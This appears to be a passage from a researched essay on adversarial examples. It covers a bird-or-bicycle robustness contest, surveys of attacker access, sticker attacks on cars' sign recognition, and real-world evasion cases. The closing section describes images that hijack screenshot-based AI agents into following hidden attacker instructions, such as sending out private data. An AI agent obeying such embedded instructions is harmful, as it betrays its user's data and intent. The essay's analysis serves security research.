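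Engineers can also address selection problems in ways that would not work against an attacker. They can tell the system to choose among designs they have already tested, or to make no choice when its confidence is low. An attacker picks the input and will avoid the safe ones. So thinking about the worst case does help with Maxwell's question, but the small budget adds very little.

### Birds and bicycles

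Researchers can also study the same unsolved problem without limiting how much an attacker may change an input. The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, which Olsson helped organise, was an attempt to do this.

Under the rules Brown and colleagues proposed, a defender submits a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. To be eligible, the model must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images, so it can't win by declining everything. Attackers get the complete code and the trained model. A single image breaks the defence if every human judge agrees that it clearly shows one of the two things and the model confidently names the other. Brown and Olsson ruled out ambiguous images, such as a bird riding a bicycle.

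Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days after the organisers selected it as a target, and the other half to attackers. The organisers planned to publish each week's attacks, and every new defence would have to withstand all the earlier ones.

These attackers have about as much freedom as a spammer writing an email from scratch, but nobody stands to gain from passing off a bird as a bicycle. The organisers chose the task because it is easy for people and hard for machines under attack. The contest is therefore still a research problem rather than a model of a real-world threat, even though it doesn't limit attackers to small changes.

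Because of that freedom, the organisers can't label attacks automatically. People have to look at each one, so the rules allow each team only ten submissions a day. Shah liked the format but doubted that methods for proving a defence secure would work here. Those methods rely on the l-infinity budget or something like it, and nobody can write down a formula for what human judges will call a bird.

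The warm-up used three fixed sets of attacked images, two with small lp changes and one with rotations and shifts. An ordinary model trained on ImageNet correctly classified 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of those in the other two sets. On a second dataset, a model trained with the method of Madry's group did worse on rotations and shifts, classifying none of those images correctly, compared with 19.6% of the images with l-infinity changes.

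In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on all three sets. Brown and colleagues wrote on the project's page that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The page has no later news. The code, now in an account belonging to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, last changed on 17 September 2020. There is no sign that the full contest ever opened, so no defence has had to survive the 90 days.

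## How the distinction fits attacks on deployed systems

The organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest planned to give attackers the complete code and the trained model. Few companies choose to expose that much of their systems.

### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. In an anonymous questionnaire from April to July 2023, they asked whether outsiders could access the training data, submit inputs (queries), see the outputs or obtain the model, and how many queries an outsider could submit.

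They compared the answers with what six kinds of attack require. One was evasion, the security field's name for attacking a trained model with adversarial examples. The others were poisoning (tampering with training data to make a model worse), backdoors (planting a trigger to use later), copying a model by studying its outputs, and two ways of inferring private facts about the training data.

All six attacks were possible against at least some of the systems. 4.1% of participants described a system that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, both of which a whitebox evasion attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% when attackers didn't need the model.

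Grosse's group also checked how many queries 11 published blackbox attacks needed.

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | about 15.5% | – |

The remaining participants didn't answer. Few companies set their limit at the number of queries that most of the attacks need, and Grosse's group conclude that researchers have been too generous to the attacker. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, though, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The last three rows add up to about 24% of the systems, and these would allow any attack that needs up to 1,000 queries.

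The sample is skewed towards Europe and North America, and the participants could only report the access they knew about. A thief who steals a model has whitebox access even if the company didn't intend to give it. The figures give some idea of how many systems an outsider could attack, but not of how many anyone would want to attack, or whether the attacker would have any reason to keep the changes small.

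### Stop signs and real cars

Gilmer and colleagues thought that someone who wanted to cause a crash would be more likely to knock down a stop sign than to alter it subtly. Researchers have also tested whether altered signs fool cars at all, which is a separate question.

The best-known result comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier mistake it for a different sign that they had chosen. In every laboratory image, the classifier made that mistake. When they filmed the sign from a moving vehicle, it made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames.

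These figures apply to the classifier the stickers were meant to fool. Jiajun Lu and colleagues had already tried images and videos from Eykholt's team on two common object detectors, which have to find a sign in a scene as well as name it. Shepherd recounts in *Three Paper Thursday* that the detectors never reported the sign the attackers wanted. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported consistent success against a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions.

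Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from brands that sell well in the United States and rebuilt three published attacks meant to stop a car from detecting a sign, including Eykholt's. Car makers keep their sign-recognition models secret, so Wang's group designed each attack against two publicly available models and hoped it would also work on the cars.

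Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made five functions to attack and 30 combinations in all. Wang's group tried each combination three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks moved from one model to another.

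Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. One used Eykholt's method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in the original tests.

The attackers' knowledge explains much of the drop from Eykholt's 100%, since that team could design its stickers for the classifier under test. It doesn't so easily explain the drop from 51.6%, because those attacks also had to work on unfamiliar models. Wang's group suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work whenever the car might detect it.

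Suppose a car gets ten separate looks at a sign, and the stickers have an 84.8% chance of fooling it at each look. If the looks are independent, the stickers will fool the car all ten times in only 19% of approaches. (Successive video frames are very similar, so the real figure would probably be higher.)

But memory doesn't explain the results very well. The one car without it still resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car on which two attacks succeeded had it. Unknown differences between the manufacturers' models may matter at least as much. Memory could even help someone who puts up a fake sign, since the car would need to detect it only once, but Wang's group didn't test fake signs on the four cars.

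The researchers drove at 5 miles an hour on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and they counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver. They didn't test whether a car would run through a junction. Still, two of the attacks made a popular car miss a stop sign in every run, so the danger is real. These attacks used stickers that anyone nearby can see, so a limit on tiny pixel changes doesn't describe them.

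### What attackers have done

Researchers carried out all these attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, to find out what criminals do. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from anyone using a model's gradient.

Apruzzese's group evidently meant adversarial examples in a narrow sense, because they easily found web pages built to deceive. A security company gave them data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The group looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades. Under the broad definition,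 a page designed to get past the detector is an adversarial example even if its author knows nothing about gradients.

This evidence has a gap because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A really successful attack would make the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, so that page wouldn't have been in the sample. The researchers end their conference slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)."

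There are good reasons why attackers might not bother with adversarial examples. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the outer ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few messages reach the deep-learning model in the innermost layer. A spammer has to get past every layer and may never see how any one of them responded.

Skill can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so the attack with the fewest queries may not have taken the least working time.

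The claim was still in use in May 2026, when *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated it for systems that detect intruders on computer networks, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. The paper does not add a new search for evidence, and it uses the claim to argue against resource-intensive defences.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. Criminals had fooled a model for money in only one of them. Fraudsters in China stole people's photographs, made deepfakes that could respond like a live person, got past a face check at a government tax office, and took $77 million. The deepfakes had to match the people being impersonated, but they didn't have to stay within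 a small distance of an existing image.

Most of the other cases were academic demonstrations or weaknesses reported to the company. One does support the researchers who want stronger models. Outsiders worked out which pieces of text made Cylance's machine-learning antivirus program treat a file as harmless, and adding that text to malware got the malware past the program. Since anyone could obtain the product and take it apart, Raff's group concluded that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

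They recommend against paying for a robust model at most companies. If an ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its inputs are hostile, they calculate that a robust replacement must be right at least 94.05% of the time to be worthwhile. This assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, none succeeds against the robust one, and all errors are equally harmful. On the same assumptions, the average loss of accuracy that Bunzel measured on CIFAR-10, 7.59 percentage points, would be worth accepting only if at least about 8% of inputs were hostile.

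The break-even share depends heavily on the assumed cost of an error, as Raff's group acknowledge. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the share falls from 8% to less than 0.1%. A bank and a photo-sorting service using the same model could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

None of these records can show how often attacks happen. Victims may not notice a successful attack, or may notice it and keep quiet or blame an ordinary error. Raff's group also left out catalogue entries that had no further documentation or relied on human effort alone, so their eight cases aren't a representative sample. Grosse's group mention that practitioners in an earlier survey had reported evasion attacks. Gradient attacks are probably not both common and conspicuous, since none appear in the public record, but a few inconspicuous ones could easily have gone unrecorded.

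### People who alter their own photographs

The Facebook users in Hendrycks's example, who alter their photos to confuse face-detection software, fit the small-perturbation problem better because they want the photos to look much the same. But many of them would accept a mild colour filter that changes every pixel by more than the usual perturbation limit.

People who alter their photographs to fool face recognition are at a disadvantage because they move first. Once they have posted a photograph and others have copied it, they can't change those copies, but whoever runs the face-recognition system can replace its model the following year. To keep working, the alteration would have to fool future models as well as current ones.

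An attacker in the physical world doesn't care about preserving an original input. One of Raff's eight cases was a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition. The patch worked much less well on models other than the one it was designed for, and Raff's group note that such an obvious sticker may attract attention. The hat can change how the wearer looks, as long as it seems ordinary to other people.

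### Instructions hidden in images

Some AI agents operate a computer for their user by taking screenshots, deciding what to do, and then clicking and typing. An image on the screen can therefore affect what such an agent does, as well as how it labels the image.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered images so that when one appeared in a screenshot, an agent would follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The image might be a desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, and the instructions might be to send private data to the attacker. The changes stayed within an l-infinity budget and looked harmless to people. The attack also worked with user requests and screen layouts that the researchers hadn't used to design it.

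This is the strongest case for taking small perturbations seriously as a threat. The attacker has an obvious motive, and a user who saw something odd might stop the agent. The technique also comes directly from work on misclassified photographs, so research done for its own sake has produced a tool criminals could use.

Attackers would need access to the agent's underlying model to design images this way, so agents built on freely downloadable models are the most exposed. Attackers can also use cruder methods. Aichberger's group cite other researchers who misled agents with conspicuous pop-ups or with instructions that people wrote themselves. A conspicuous pop-up may be enough if the agent works while its user is away.

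Aichberger's group argue that hidden instructions have an advantage here because filters are getting better at catching written ones. That is a good reason to avoid readable text, but an attacker can avoid it without keeping the lp change small. As with the online ads that Tramèr's group altered, viewers never see an earlier version of the picture, so the attacker could post a busy abstract pattern that resembles no existing photograph. In the terms of Gilmer's group, the attacker needs a non-suspicious input, and staying close to an ordinary photograph is one convenient way to get it.

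The original matters more if the attacker tampers with an image that people already know, such as a company's logo. But people don't remember logos pixel by pixel, so the attacker could probably exceed the usual budgets without anyone noticing. Software that compares the file with a stored copy, on the other hand, could detect a change to a single pixel. Neither kind of check is a reason to set the budget at 8/255.

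As with the cars, an attacker has to do more than fool the model. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put image patches on web pages they controlled and tested them on five agents or underlying models. Over 600 trials, the highest of their three success measures was 84.5%. When they required the whole attack to work, from the screenshot to a real effect on the computer, the figure was 20.3%. That rate may still be enough for an attacker who can post the same image on thousands of pages.
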